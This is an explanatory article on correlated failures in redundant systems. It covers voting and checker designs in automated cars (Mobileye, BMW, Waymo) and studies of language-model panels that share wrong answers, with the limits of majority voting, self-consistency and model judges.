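Building the channels differently may reduce shared errors, but it also makes these false alarms more likely because healthy channels agree less closely. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier designs and notes that diverse channels produce inconsistent outputs, so traditional majority voting doesn't suit them.

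### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

*A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2024) describes a design by Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, that chooses between driving plans without combining them. A Primary system proposes a plan, a Fallback prepares its own, and a Guardian judges whether the Primary's plan is safe. The car follows the Primary's plan if the Guardian accepts it, and the Fallback's plan if the Guardian rejects it.

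The design tolerates the failure of any one of the three:

| What fails | What the other two do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The Guardian rejects the unsafe plan, and the Fallback has a safe one | The car follows the Fallback |
| Guardian | The Primary and the Fallback both have safe plans | Either choice is safe |
| Fallback | The Guardian accepts the Primary's safe plan | The car follows the Primary |

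This gives the same protection as two-out-of-three voting, but no two plans have to match. The argument holds whatever caused the single failure, so it doesn't yet assume independence.

Independence matters for the further claim that two of the three will hardly ever fail together. Three combinations are dangerous:

- The Primary and the Guardian both miss a pedestrian, so the Guardian accepts a plan that hits him.
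- The Primary and the Fallback both have unsafe plans, so the Guardian correctly rejects one and hands control to the other.
- The Guardian wrongly rejects a safe plan while the Fallback's plan is unsafe.

As in the beta-factor example, if the systems share even a tenth of their failures, such double failures are far more common than they would be with independent systems.

The Guardian therefore needs its own evidence about the road. If it checked the Primary's plan against the Primary's list of detected objects, it could catch a planning error, such as a path that runs too close to a parked car, but it could not detect that a pedestrian was missing from the list.

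A rule that chooses between whole plans can also cause trouble by switching too often. If the Guardian's decision changes several times a second, the car may start to steer, then brake, then steer again, following a path that neither system planned. After switching to the Fallback, a practical design has to keep it in control long enough to finish the manoeuvre.

### Designs that also check the fallback

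Mobileye's design belongs to a family called doer/checker/fallback, in which one subsystem drives, a second checks it, and a third takes over if the check fails. Drago and colleagues describe two versions, both of which also check the fallback's plan.

In the channel-wise version, a single monitoring system checks the plans of both the normal driving system and the fallback against its own model of the surroundings. A simple decision unit then selects a plan. The decision unit also sends the commands it received to the monitor, which compares them with those it received directly from the driving systems. This can expose a Byzantine fault, in which a driving system sends a harmless plan to the monitor and a dangerous one to the decision unit.

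The layer-wise version has one checker for the normal driving system and another for the fallback. AD-EYE, a related design, is closer to Mobileye's. The AD-EYE supervisor sets limits for the normal channel and transfers control to a fallback if that channel exceeds them, but nothing checks the fallback.

Checking the fallback matters when both driving systems are wrong. Under Mobileye's rule, the car follows the Fallback's unsafe plan. In the channel-wise design, a working monitor rejects both plans and the car carries out its stored stop. This is better than following a plan known to be unsafe, but the computers prepared the stop earlier, so it may not suit what has happened since. Drago and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the stop succeeds 85 percent of the time.

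The single monitor also creates a new weakness. If it goes silent, the car immediately makes the stored stop, even though both driving systems still work. At the assumed success rate, this failure has a 15 percent chance of ending dangerously. The layer-wise design avoids the problem because when one checker goes silent, control simply passes to the other layer, which has its own checker.

### Daruma: comparing what each channel has detected

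A channel can misread a scene even when none of its parts is broken. Its camera may not detect a pedestrian in the rain, or its software may predict that a cyclist will go straight when he is about to turn. The car industry calls these weaknesses functional insufficiencies, to distinguish them from faults such as a failed memory chip.

Fu and colleagues, at the chipmaker NXP and two Dutch research institutions, analysed more than 2,500 disengagements that companies testing automated cars reported to California for 2021. A disengagement is when automated driving ends unexpectedly, often because the test driver takes over. Functional insufficiencies seem to have caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did. The ratio is approximate because the companies describe events in different levels of detail and the researchers found many of the reports ambiguous.

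They also watched more than 10 hours of public road-test videos. Many show the car's display next to the street, which let them spot objects on the road that were missing from the display. They then ran three driving programs, Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot, through the same simulated scenario. The results suggested that switching to another program at the right moment could avoid some errors, even if the other program was less advanced overall.

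They used this work to develop Daruma, a design that tests each channel's plan against every channel's view of the scene. In the hypothetical case below, only channel B has detected a pedestrian.

| Plan | In A's view | In B's view | In C's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: continue | clear | hits pedestrian | clear |
| B: brake | clear | clear | clear |
| C: continue | clear | hits pedestrian | clear |

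If the channels voted on whether there is a pedestrian, B would lose two to one. The cross-check can still favour B, because its plan is the only one that looks safe in every channel's view of the scene. A channel that disagrees with the others can therefore prevail if following its plan has little downside. The voting rule at Perpignan, by contrast, discarded the only correct sensor.

But B may be wrong. If a car braked hard whenever one channel detected something, it would often stop for nothing, and the car behind might hit it. Daruma combines the cross-checks with ordinary fault detection to give each channel a safety score, and an arbiter picks the channel that drives. Fu and colleagues leave the formula for the score and tests of the cross-check, in simulation and on the road, to later research. Their experiment shows that a well-timed switch could help, but the right moment is much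 easier to identify for a person reviewing the results afterwards than for an arbiter in a moving car.

Daruma also needs at least one channel to detect the danger. If A, B and C all miss the pedestrian, every entry in the table becomes "clear".

### BMW's vote on emergency braking

BMW uses a vote on a single question instead of comparing plans. Its Personal Pilot L3 system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, drivers may take their eyes off the road but must take over when prompted.

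*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains its safety method with a simplified design. One channel uses radar, one a camera and one lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each channel tracks the objects ahead and calculates the car's stopping distance. If an object in the car's lane is closer than that, the channel requests emergency braking. The car brakes if at least two channels request it.

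A separate "comfort channel" does the normal driving. The vote has an effect only if the comfort channel has not responded strongly enough to a hazard, so the emergency channels can stay simple and don't need to account for how smooth the ride is. The production car's arrangement is somewhat more complicated. Its comfort channel combines data from all the sensors, and the car switches to a fallback path if two or more of the separate sensor channels detect that it has broken a safety limit. Werling and colleagues note that this arrangement strongly resembles doer/checker/fallback and Mobileye's design.

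The vote protects equally against missed and false objects. If one channel misses a stopped car, the other two can still trigger the brakes, but one channel that detects a nonexistent car can't trigger them alone.

Two late detections can still outvote a timely one, because the vote triggers braking only when a second of the three channels requests it. At 60 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s² and no delay, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. If one channel requests braking at 20 metres but the other two detect the obstacle only at 15, braking starts at 15 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h, unless the comfort channel has already slowed it down.

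### How much testing the vote saves

Redundancy appeals to BMW's engineers partly because it reduces the testing they need. In one of their examples, three sensors each meet the same 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The numbers are illustrative, as are the others in their paper. They estimate the probability of a miss as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

so that a sensor with no misses in a short test doesn't count as perfect. The estimates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

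*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. Supporting that figure by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many.

The saving comes entirely from assuming that the sensors' errors are independent. The totals 0, 1 and 2 don't show whether two sensors missed the same pedestrian. If sensor 3 also missed the pedestrian that sensor 2 missed, the vote failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the calculated rate. Even if the records show no joint misses, the same formula gives a probability of 1 in 1,002 for a joint miss, and confirming a much lower figure requires long tests, as it does for multi-version programs.

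Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and regard a model of the dependencies as essential for a proper risk assessment. They give a good reason not to rely on whole-car tests alone. In another example, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the car's lane. The car meets this situation once every 50 hours, a collision has a 10 percent chance of killing someone, and the engineers allow one death per billion hours from this cause. The car can therefore fail to avoid the vehicle only once in 2 million encounters:

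10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Engineers cannot stage 2 million such encounters on a test track, so they have to infer the reliability of the whole system from its parts. The quality of that estimate depends on what they know about how the parts fail together.

### Why each channel keeps its full safety rating

Because a software error in one redundant channel can't trigger or block the brakes alone, engineers may be able to build each channel to a lower standard. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software, sometimes allows this. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can meet a D requirement with two B-rated parts, but the parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original safety requirement by itself.

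BMW's sensor channels do not meet the last condition. The car is required to avoid obstacles, but every channel occasionally misses one even when its software runs as designed. Each channel in the example therefore keeps the B rating of the whole function.

Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard. They think a numerical analysis of how software faults and sensor weaknesses interact could justify lower ratings, if the industry agreed on the assumptions. But the current rule has some merit, because whenever the camera misses an obstacle, the car needs both the radar and the lidar, and the vote no longer protects it from a software error in either. Lower ratings would make such an error more likely in channels that already miss obstacles occasionally.

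### A model of four designs

Drago and colleagues compared triple modular redundancy with the channel-wise, layer-wise and AD-EYE designs for a Level 4 motorway system, which must drive without human supervision in the conditions it is built for. They modelled how each design moves from working normally to either a safe stop or an unsafe state as its parts fail. Two of the five researchers work at TTTech Auto, a company in the industry.

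In the model, each complex subsystem, such as a driving channel or a monitor, failed on average once per 100,000 hours. In the main analysis, 12.5 percent of these failures were shared, affecting two or more complex subsystems at once. A failed subsystem sent wrong outputs in 30 percent of cases and went silent in the rest. Simple units such as voters failed on average once per million hours, always silently and independently. The model did not include repairs.

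The results up to 35,000 hours show a trade-off between staying safe and staying in service:

| Design | Safety | Average time until it stops or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | highest | intermediate |
| Channel-wise | second by the later part of the period | short |
| Triple redundancy, healthy channels rarely disagree | good at first, then falls below channel-wise | among the longest |
| AD-EYE | lower than the three above | short |
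| Triple redundancy, healthy channels often disagree | lowest | shortest |

Triple redundancy performs badly when healthy channels often disagree, because each disagreement leads to a stored stop. The highest rate of disagreement between healthy channels in the study is once in 10,000 hours. If 15 percent of the resulting stops go wrong, they alone cause 1.5 dangerous events per 100,000 hours, which is more often than any one channel fails for any reason.

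Drago and colleagues raised the shared fraction of failures from 5 percent to 15 or 20 percent (the paper gives both figures), but did not run the model without shared failures. The ranking by average time in service stayed the same, and the long-run split between safe and unsafe endings hardly changed. Every design lasted as long or longer when more failures were shared.

A design that stops at the first failure lasts longer when its subsystems share some failures, because there are fewer separate failure events. With three subsystems that each fail once in 100,000 hours, the first failure comes after about 33,000 hours on average if all failures are separate. If a fifth of the failures are shared, the average rises to about 38,000 hours, but the first failure is more likely to disable several subsystems together.

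The model runs for thousands of hours without repairs, so this doesn't show that shared failures matter little on the road. A private car driven 400 hours a year, the figure Werling and colleagues use, would take 87 years to reach 35,000 hours. The table below applies the study's failure rates to the simpler question of how likely a system with three channels is to lose at least two of them.

| Time since all three channels worked | No shared failures | 12.5 percent of failures shared |
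|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 80,000 |
| 5,000 hours | 0.7 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 35,000 hours | 21 percent | 21 percent |

After 35,000 hours, separate failures have had so long to accumulate that shared ones make no visible difference. If a workshop or a reliable self-test confirms every 10 hours that all the channels work, shared failures make the loss of two channels about 400 times as likely. A maintained car is much closer to the 10-hour case, so the study's finding that the shared fraction hardly affects the outcome should not apply to it.

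Some of the other assumptions also favour particular designs. The model uses the same shared fraction for three similar driving channels as for one driving channel with a much simpler checker, although designers separate the checker partly to reduce that fraction. It also assumes that the two voters, which are identical, never fail from the same cause. Drago and colleagues justify this by saying that engineers can verify such simple units completely. That is reasonable for the program, but less so for a shared power supply or a bad batch of chips.

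The model also treats a failure as permanent. A camera that misses one pedestrian and detects the next does not count as failed, so we can learn little from the study about the momentary misreadings that Fu and colleagues found behind most disengagements. Drago and colleagues call their results indicative and note that they have not checked them against real systems.

### Whether cameras, radar and lidar fail independently

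There are good physical reasons to expect different sensors to fail at different times. Darkness affects a camera but not lidar, which supplies its own light. Mobileye's True Redundancy system, as Fu and colleagues describe it, uses this difference by giving one channel only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own model of the surroundings without exchanging sensor data.

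Using different kinds of sensors in each channel removes errors that arise in one kind of sensor, but the channels may still face the same difficult scene or share a mistake in the software that interprets it. Most of the examples below come from Werling and colleagues, but those about the lane estimate and the labels are hypothetical.

| What the channels share | How they could fail together |
|---|---|
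| The scene | Radar and lidar software both struggle to separate a stationary object from the background |
| Weather | Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery |
| The car's speed | All three channels detect obstacles later when the car is moving faster |
| Map and lane estimate | An outdated map puts the obstacle in the next lane, so every channel ignores it |
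| Training labels | People label the training data by one rule, which teaches every channel to ignore the same kind of object |
| Requirements | Nobody requires the car to slow down for potholes, so no channel looks for them |

The stationary objects have the same effect as the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Suppose radar and lidar each miss 1 moving object in 1,000 but 1 stationary object in 10, and 1 percent of objects are stationary. Each sensor then misses about 2 objects in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same object about 101 times per million, compared with the 4 expected if their misses were independent.

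BMW's method deals with this by estimating each sensor's performance separately for each kind of scene. On a test track, the engineers vary factors such as speed and the angle of the obstacle. They keep even a weak factor in their model if it affects more than one channel. They also train the three channels on separate sets of data and look for errors in the training tools. These precautions are sensible, but they address only the shared causes that somebody has thought of.

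Changing how the car drives can be a better remedy for a shared weakness than adding another sensor. Werling and colleagues simulated their example of the partly blocked lane and found about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, roughly seven times their limit for all situations combined. Speed was the main cause because it delayed detection in every channel and lengthened the braking distance. The engineers solved this by limiting how much faster the car could go than the traffic in the next lane, which gave every channel more time, whatever the reason for its late detection.

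### The same mistake in two Waymo cars

The software can also misjudge how an object will move even when all the sensors detect it correctly. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, explaining that the cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions.

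Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, but having different types of sensor helps little if one prediction program interprets all their results. Like Ariane 5's two inertial units, the two cars that misjudged the pickup ran the same software and met the same unusual input. Two human drivers might both have misjudged it too, but they would not have shared a program that made the mistake likely for both.

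Waymo has since recalled software for other errors that its cars shared. It issued one recall in May 2025 because the cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers, and another in December 2025 because they could drive past stopped school buses. An advantage of a fleet over a rocket with two identical units is that the company can correct an error in all the other cars after the first few reveal it, although the two collisions in Phoenix happened too close together for that.

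### Measuring joint misses

Engineers can test whether two sensors fail independently by comparing one sensor's overall miss rate with its miss rate on objects that the other has missed. If lidar misses 2 objects in 1,000 overall and its errors are independent of the camera's, it should also miss about 2 in 1,000 of the objects that the camera has missed. A much higher rate means that the sensors share a weakness. In the example with stationary objects, radar misses about 5 percent of the objects that lidar misses, which is 25 times its overall rate.

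BMW's paper contains no measured rate of this kind and notes that such dependence is hard to estimate because good sensors rarely fail. Ordinary driving records also tend to make the rate look too low. Engineers can use lidar data to find an object that the camera missed, but an object that every sensor missed goes unrecorded unless the car hits it or a person notices it. A fair measurement needs a separate record of what was on the road, such as the known positions of obstacles that engineers have placed on a test track.

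## Panels of language models that agree on wrong answers

Shared errors are easier to count in language models than in the sensors of automated cars, because researchers can give many models the same exam, mark their answers against a key and see how often they get the same questions wrong.

The results matter because developers often put a question to several models, or to one model several times, and trust the most common answer. With a single model, this method is called self-consistency. Developers also use one model to judge another's answers. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* compares trusting agreement among models to sending three engineers to check a bridge and trusting a conclusion they all reach. It argues that models trained on similar data with similar techniques can all be wrong in the same way, and that this looks like a successful check to a person watching the system.

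Repeating a question removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not errors that the model usually makes. As with separately written programs, voting lowers accuracy once each attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. For a model that alternates between two answers, the majority of 51 attempts is right 93 percent of the time if each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right, but only 7 percent of the time if that chance is 40 percent.

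### Agreement when both are wrong

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that choose among them at random will match a third of the time. With ten options, they will match a ninth of the time. Kim and colleagues used results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

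| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The Helm models look much more alike in the raw figures mostly because the two datasets differ in the number of answer options. After subtracting chance, agreement between Helm pairs is 40 percent of the way from random matching to complete agreement, compared with 34 percent for Hugging Face pairs. Nearly every pair matched more often than random choice would predict. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and they also tended to differ from human ratings in similar ways.

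However, models that err independently can agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If 70 percent of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 20 percent to another and 10 percent to the third, two such models will match 54 percent of the time when both are wrong (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²).

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. They gave 38 models ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had each model answer every question five times. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question attracts the same wrong answer. Their score is

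κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Of the cases where at least one model was wrong, the observed value is the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. Suppose each model is wrong 30 percent of the time and two wrong answers to these questions match half the time. If the models erred independently, both would be wrong in 0.09/0.51, or 17.6 percent, of the cases with an error, and the expected value would be half of that, or 8.8 percent. An observed value of 20 percent gives a κ of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

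Tieman and Markou measured how alike two models write by how much better a compression program shortened their texts together than separately. The average κ was 0.17 among the most similar pairs and 0.09 among the least similar. The association was modest but had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. Individual pairs varied much more. On GPQA Diamond, the uncorrected rate of shared wrong answers was 47 percent for one pair and 2 percent for another, so a developer could avoid a good deal of overlap by measuring this rate before choosing a panel.

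κ can be positive even when two models reason differently. Its expected value uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model also raise κ, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of separately written programs. Subtracting the effect of a tempting option helps researchers compare pairs of models, but it doesn't make a vote safer. A person who relies on the vote gets the same wrong answer whether the models' training or the question's wording caused it.

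### Better models share more of their remaining errors

Kim and colleagues accounted for models that came from the same company and still found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company and sharing a basic design each added 7 or 8 points.

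A developer who builds a panel from the three best models available therefore gets the models whose errors overlap most. That can still be the right choice, because strong models make fewer errors. If two weak models are both wrong on 20 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, they agree on a wrong answer 10 percent of the time. If two strong models are both wrong on 4 percent and do so on three-quarters of those, they agree on a wrong answer only 3 percent of the time. But because their errors overlap, the second strong model adds less to the panel than its own accuracy suggests.

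Shared errors also distort scores when one model judges others. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because errors they shared with it counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

### Fifty answers from one model

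Consistency within a single model can be even more misleading. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. They asked three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics competition, repeating each question 50 times.

On 77 percent of the GPQA questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its attempts. That answer was wrong for 48 percent of those questions. The mid-sized model, GPT-4.1 mini, was that consistent on fewer questions, and its consistent answers were wrong 36 percent of the time. The two models had about the same overall accuracy, so the larger model's greater consistency did not indicate that it was right more often.

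Some of the consistency came from the order of the answer options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56 percent of them.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models are far better at such questions, so the 48 percent figure is a poor guide to current systems. The audit also used only multiple-choice and numerical questions. The method's weakness is more general, because asking one model the same question 50 times still gives only one source of evidence.

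Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three models from another company, Anthropic, on 46 of the GPQA questions. The last column gives the probability of at least as many matches as observed if the wrong answers were unrelated, allowing for each model's preference for certain letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected matches | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
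| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The result for Opus misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so it could be chance. Twelve questions are too few to show that Opus shares fewer errors with GPT-4.1 than the other two do. The other results also rest on only 14 or 15 questions each, and all three rows use the same GPT-4.1 answers. Ding calls the comparison exploratory. It is useful mainly because its results are in the same direction as those from Kim and colleagues' much larger sample.

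### Why fifteen models lost to one

A benchmark published in October 2026 shows how shared errors affect a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The models had no internet access.

| Method | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.746 |
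| Majority vote of all 15 | 0.843 |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.905 |
| At least one of the 15 right | 0.984 |

The vote did much better than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help because the models fail together is only part of the explanation. The vote lost to the best model for two reasons.

One problem was that the voters differed in quality. The weakest model scored 0.577, but its vote counted as much as Gemini's. If only the four strongest models can answer a question and the other 11 all give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins 11 to 4.

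The models' wrong answers also tended to fall on the same option. Suppose six of the 15 models are right and nine are wrong. If the nine split evenly over the three wrong options, the right answer wins by six votes to three. Manrique and colleagues report that failing models chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At that rate, about eight of the nine would vote together, and the wrong answer would win. If the models had erred independently, with the same individual scores, the majority would have been right on more than 98 percent of the questions.

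The 87 percent figure should also be corrected for chance. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random choice would already give 67 percent on questions that two models missed, and the share would always be 100 percent on questions that only one model missed. Failing models probably do tend to choose the same wrong option, given how far the vote fell short of 98 percent, but the 87 percent figure exaggerates this tendency.

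The 98.4 percent in the last row of the table is about what random guessing would produce. Fifteen models that guessed at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Manrique and colleagues say that the collective "knows" the answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, though no voting rule can extract it. These models did not guess at random, but on hard questions a lone correct answer may be luck. The gap between 0.843 and 0.984 is therefore a poor measure of how much a better way of choosing could recover.

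### The 67-model study and its correction

*Model Redundancy Doesn't Mean Safety*, a trade-press article from TeckNexus, reported that 67 leading models "increasingly fail together". The article described the study as TeckNexus's own research and said that nobody had published the method in enough detail to repeat it. The study appears to be *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a June 2026 preprint that does describe its method and name its tests.

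The preprint starts from a simple limit. A system that returns one of its models' answers, whether by voting or by picking a model for each question, cannot be right when every model is wrong. Its accuracy can therefore be no higher than

1 − P(all models wrong)

Researchers usually report how strongly errors are correlated between pairs of models, but according to the preprint, these correlations are not enough to determine the limit. In the hypothetical example below, there are two panels of three models, and each panel answers four questions.

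| Question | Models wrong in panel 1 | Models wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | none |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise statistic is the same. But a majority of the models is wrong on one question in panel 1 and on three in panel 2. Panel 2 still has the higher limit, because on every question at least one of its models is right. Finding out how a panel will perform therefore requires testing all its models together.

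That argument still holds, but the preprint's main measurement was wrong. In June, the preprint reported that all 67 models had failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2 percent, more than twice what its statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. In September, the study's website, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), published a correction after an audit traced all 17 cases to evaluation errors. Sixteen were marking errors, often because the answer key contained an entry such as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match. In the other case, an answer had been cut short. After the correction, there were no questions that every model failed, and the best model's score rose from 0.836 to 0.988.

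A second result from the June version also disappeared. That version removed the answer options from 79 GPQA questions and found 10 that every model then missed, which suggested that open questions expose shared blind spots. But most of those 10 could not be answered without their options. At least one model correctly answered each of 54 questions that were answerable without options.

The corrected study supports almost the opposite of the TeckNexus headline. The June version reported that the gap between observed and predicted joint failures grew as the researchers added models to the pool, not that models became more alike over time. On the mathematics test, that gap came from the faulty marking.

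Even so, zero failures in 330 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1 percent. Counting only the questions that every model fails is also a lenient test of a panel, because a vote can fail even when some of the models are right. On the Colombian questions, all 15 models failed on 1.6 percent, but the vote failed on 15.7 percent.

The June preprint's results on voting are more relevant to that problem, though they predate the correction and need some caution. On the harder questions, majority votes by 455 sets of three models scored on average 10 percentage points below the best model in each set. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points. This fits the Colombian result, since mixing models helps when they are about equally good and can hurt when they are not.

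### When the answer key is wrong

Faulty answer keys could also explain shared errors in general. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they are marked as sharing an error.

Wrong answer keys could also make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 20 of them with a wrong key, and the models err independently and at random. Two models that answer 60 percent of the questions correctly will give the same answer on about 35 percent of those where the key marks both wrong, close to the third expected by chance. Two that answer 90 percent correctly will match on about 68 percent, because wrong keys account for most of their apparent joint errors. Kim and colleagues' finding that better models share more errors could therefore be partly due to wrong keys.

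Such questions appear in the other studies too. All four models in Ding's comparison missed six of the 46 questions, and on one of these every model answered D where the answer key gives B. Manrique and colleagues found the option "thirty percent (10%)" in their own benchmark, even though experts had reviewed every question. Two more of their ten hardest questions were about a document that the models had not received.

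Wrong answer keys can't explain all of the agreement. They affect models from every company alike, so they don't account for the extra agreement that Kim and colleagues found among models from the same company. Tieman and Markou's correction also removes some of the effect of wrong keys, because a wrong key raises the expected agreement along with the observed agreement. The circle error that many coding agents made in the interceptor programs doesn't depend on a key at all, since anyone can check the geometry. Reading the questions that every model gets wrong before drawing conclusions from them is a sensible precaution, which the 67-model study adopted late.

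### Three models reading one record

In these exams, a model has only the question and what it learned in training. Models that review real decisions also read logs, documents and monitoring data, and an error in those sources can lead a model to a wrong conclusion even if its reasoning is sound.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, measure this weakness by counting faults. Suppose several models must approve an action, such as shutting down a spare database. He and Yu list the possible faults, such as an outdated monitoring record, and trace which models each could reach. They then find the smallest number of faults that could together reach enough models to approve the action.

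The table applies this count to panels of three reviewers in which two approvals are enough.

| Panel | Counting faults in the records | Also counting a flaw in a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, one record | 1 | 1 |
| One model run three times, each on a separate record | 2 | 1 |
| Three different models, each on a separate record | 2 | 2 |

If the single record in the first row wrongly shows the database as idle, all three models may approve the shutdown. Using models from three companies does not protect against this. In the second row, one wrong record reaches only one reviewer, so a wrong majority requires a second wrong record. This advantage depends on the model being sound, because all three reviewers would share any flaw in it.

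This is different from a Byzantine fault, according to He and Yu. Exchanging data would not help the first panel, because its members already have the same record.

Adding reviewers can make a panel more vulnerable to a shared fault. If two more models that read the first record join the panel in the third row, and approval still requires only two votes, a fault in that record reaches three reviewers. That is enough to approve the action, so the count falls from 2 to 1. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers can never raise the count while the required number of approvals stays the same. The remedy is to require more approvals or to replace the shared sources.

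The count also depends on how far back anyone has traced the data. Two reviewers that use different software services may appear separate until someone discovers that both services read the same database. He and Yu show that such discoveries can lower the count but never raise it, so a panel's published figure may be too high.

Their paper offers proofs and simulations, but no results from real panels of models. In the simulations, He and Yu programmed how faults spread from records to reviewers. They also provide 120 tasks for testing real models. Until someone runs those tests, the count shows which reviewers a fault could reach, but not how often it would mislead them. A good model might, for example, notice that a record is three days old and refuse to approve.

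The count also leaves out how likely each fault is. One fault is enough to mislead a panel that relies on a single record, but if that record is wrong only once in 10,000 decisions, this seldom happens. With three independent records, it takes two faults to mislead the panel. If each record is wrong once in 100 decisions, at least two will be wrong together about 3 times in 10,000. The second panel would therefore be wrong about three times as often as the first, even though it is twice as robust by this count.

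### What panels are still good for

The studies that count shared errors also show that many errors are not shared. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave different answers 40 percent of the time, and a program that compared their answers would have caught all of those cases. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models also helped with programs written by coding agents, but only partly.

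In Ding's data, answers that a model gave consistently were more likely to be right for every model and test, although the link was weak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 37 percent of the GPQA questions overall, but on only 20 percent of those where at least 80 percent of its attempts agreed.

The Colombian results are the best evidence for using disagreement as a warning. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95 percent of the time. On the other 205 questions, the majority was right 79 percent of the time. A lawyer who accepted the unanimous answers and correctly resolved the rest would have ended up with at most 5 wrong answers, compared with 29 for the best single model.

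That is a fail-safe use of the panel, but the lawyer would have had to look at two-thirds of the questions. A panel of two or three strong models would raise fewer false alarms, but its members would share more of their errors.

A panel is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows which model is best. Manrique and colleagues could identify Gemini as the best only because they had an answer key for 305 questions. For a new kind of question with no key, the vote would on average do better than a model picked at random. With a key for even a few hundred questions, choosing the best model may be cheaper and more accurate than using a panel.

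Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign in ambiguous or novel situations. Treating all unanimous answers this way would waste effort, because they were the most reliable answers on the Colombian test. The suggestion makes more sense where a wrong answer would do serious harm and the models have all relied on the same source.

### Another model or another kind of evidence

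Suppose 10 percent of the programs a model writes are wrong. Each check below passes 95 percent of the correct programs, but the checks differ in how many wrong ones they pass. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Check | Wrong programs that pass | Wrong among all that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 10% |
| A second model with similar weaknesses | 60% | 6.6% |
| A second and a third such model | 54% | 6.2% |
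| Running the program on a test | 10% | 1.2% |

The third model adds almost nothing because it accepts nine-tenths of the mistakes that the second accepted. The test does better because its result depends on the program's behaviour, not on whether a reviewer finds the same faulty reasoning convincing.

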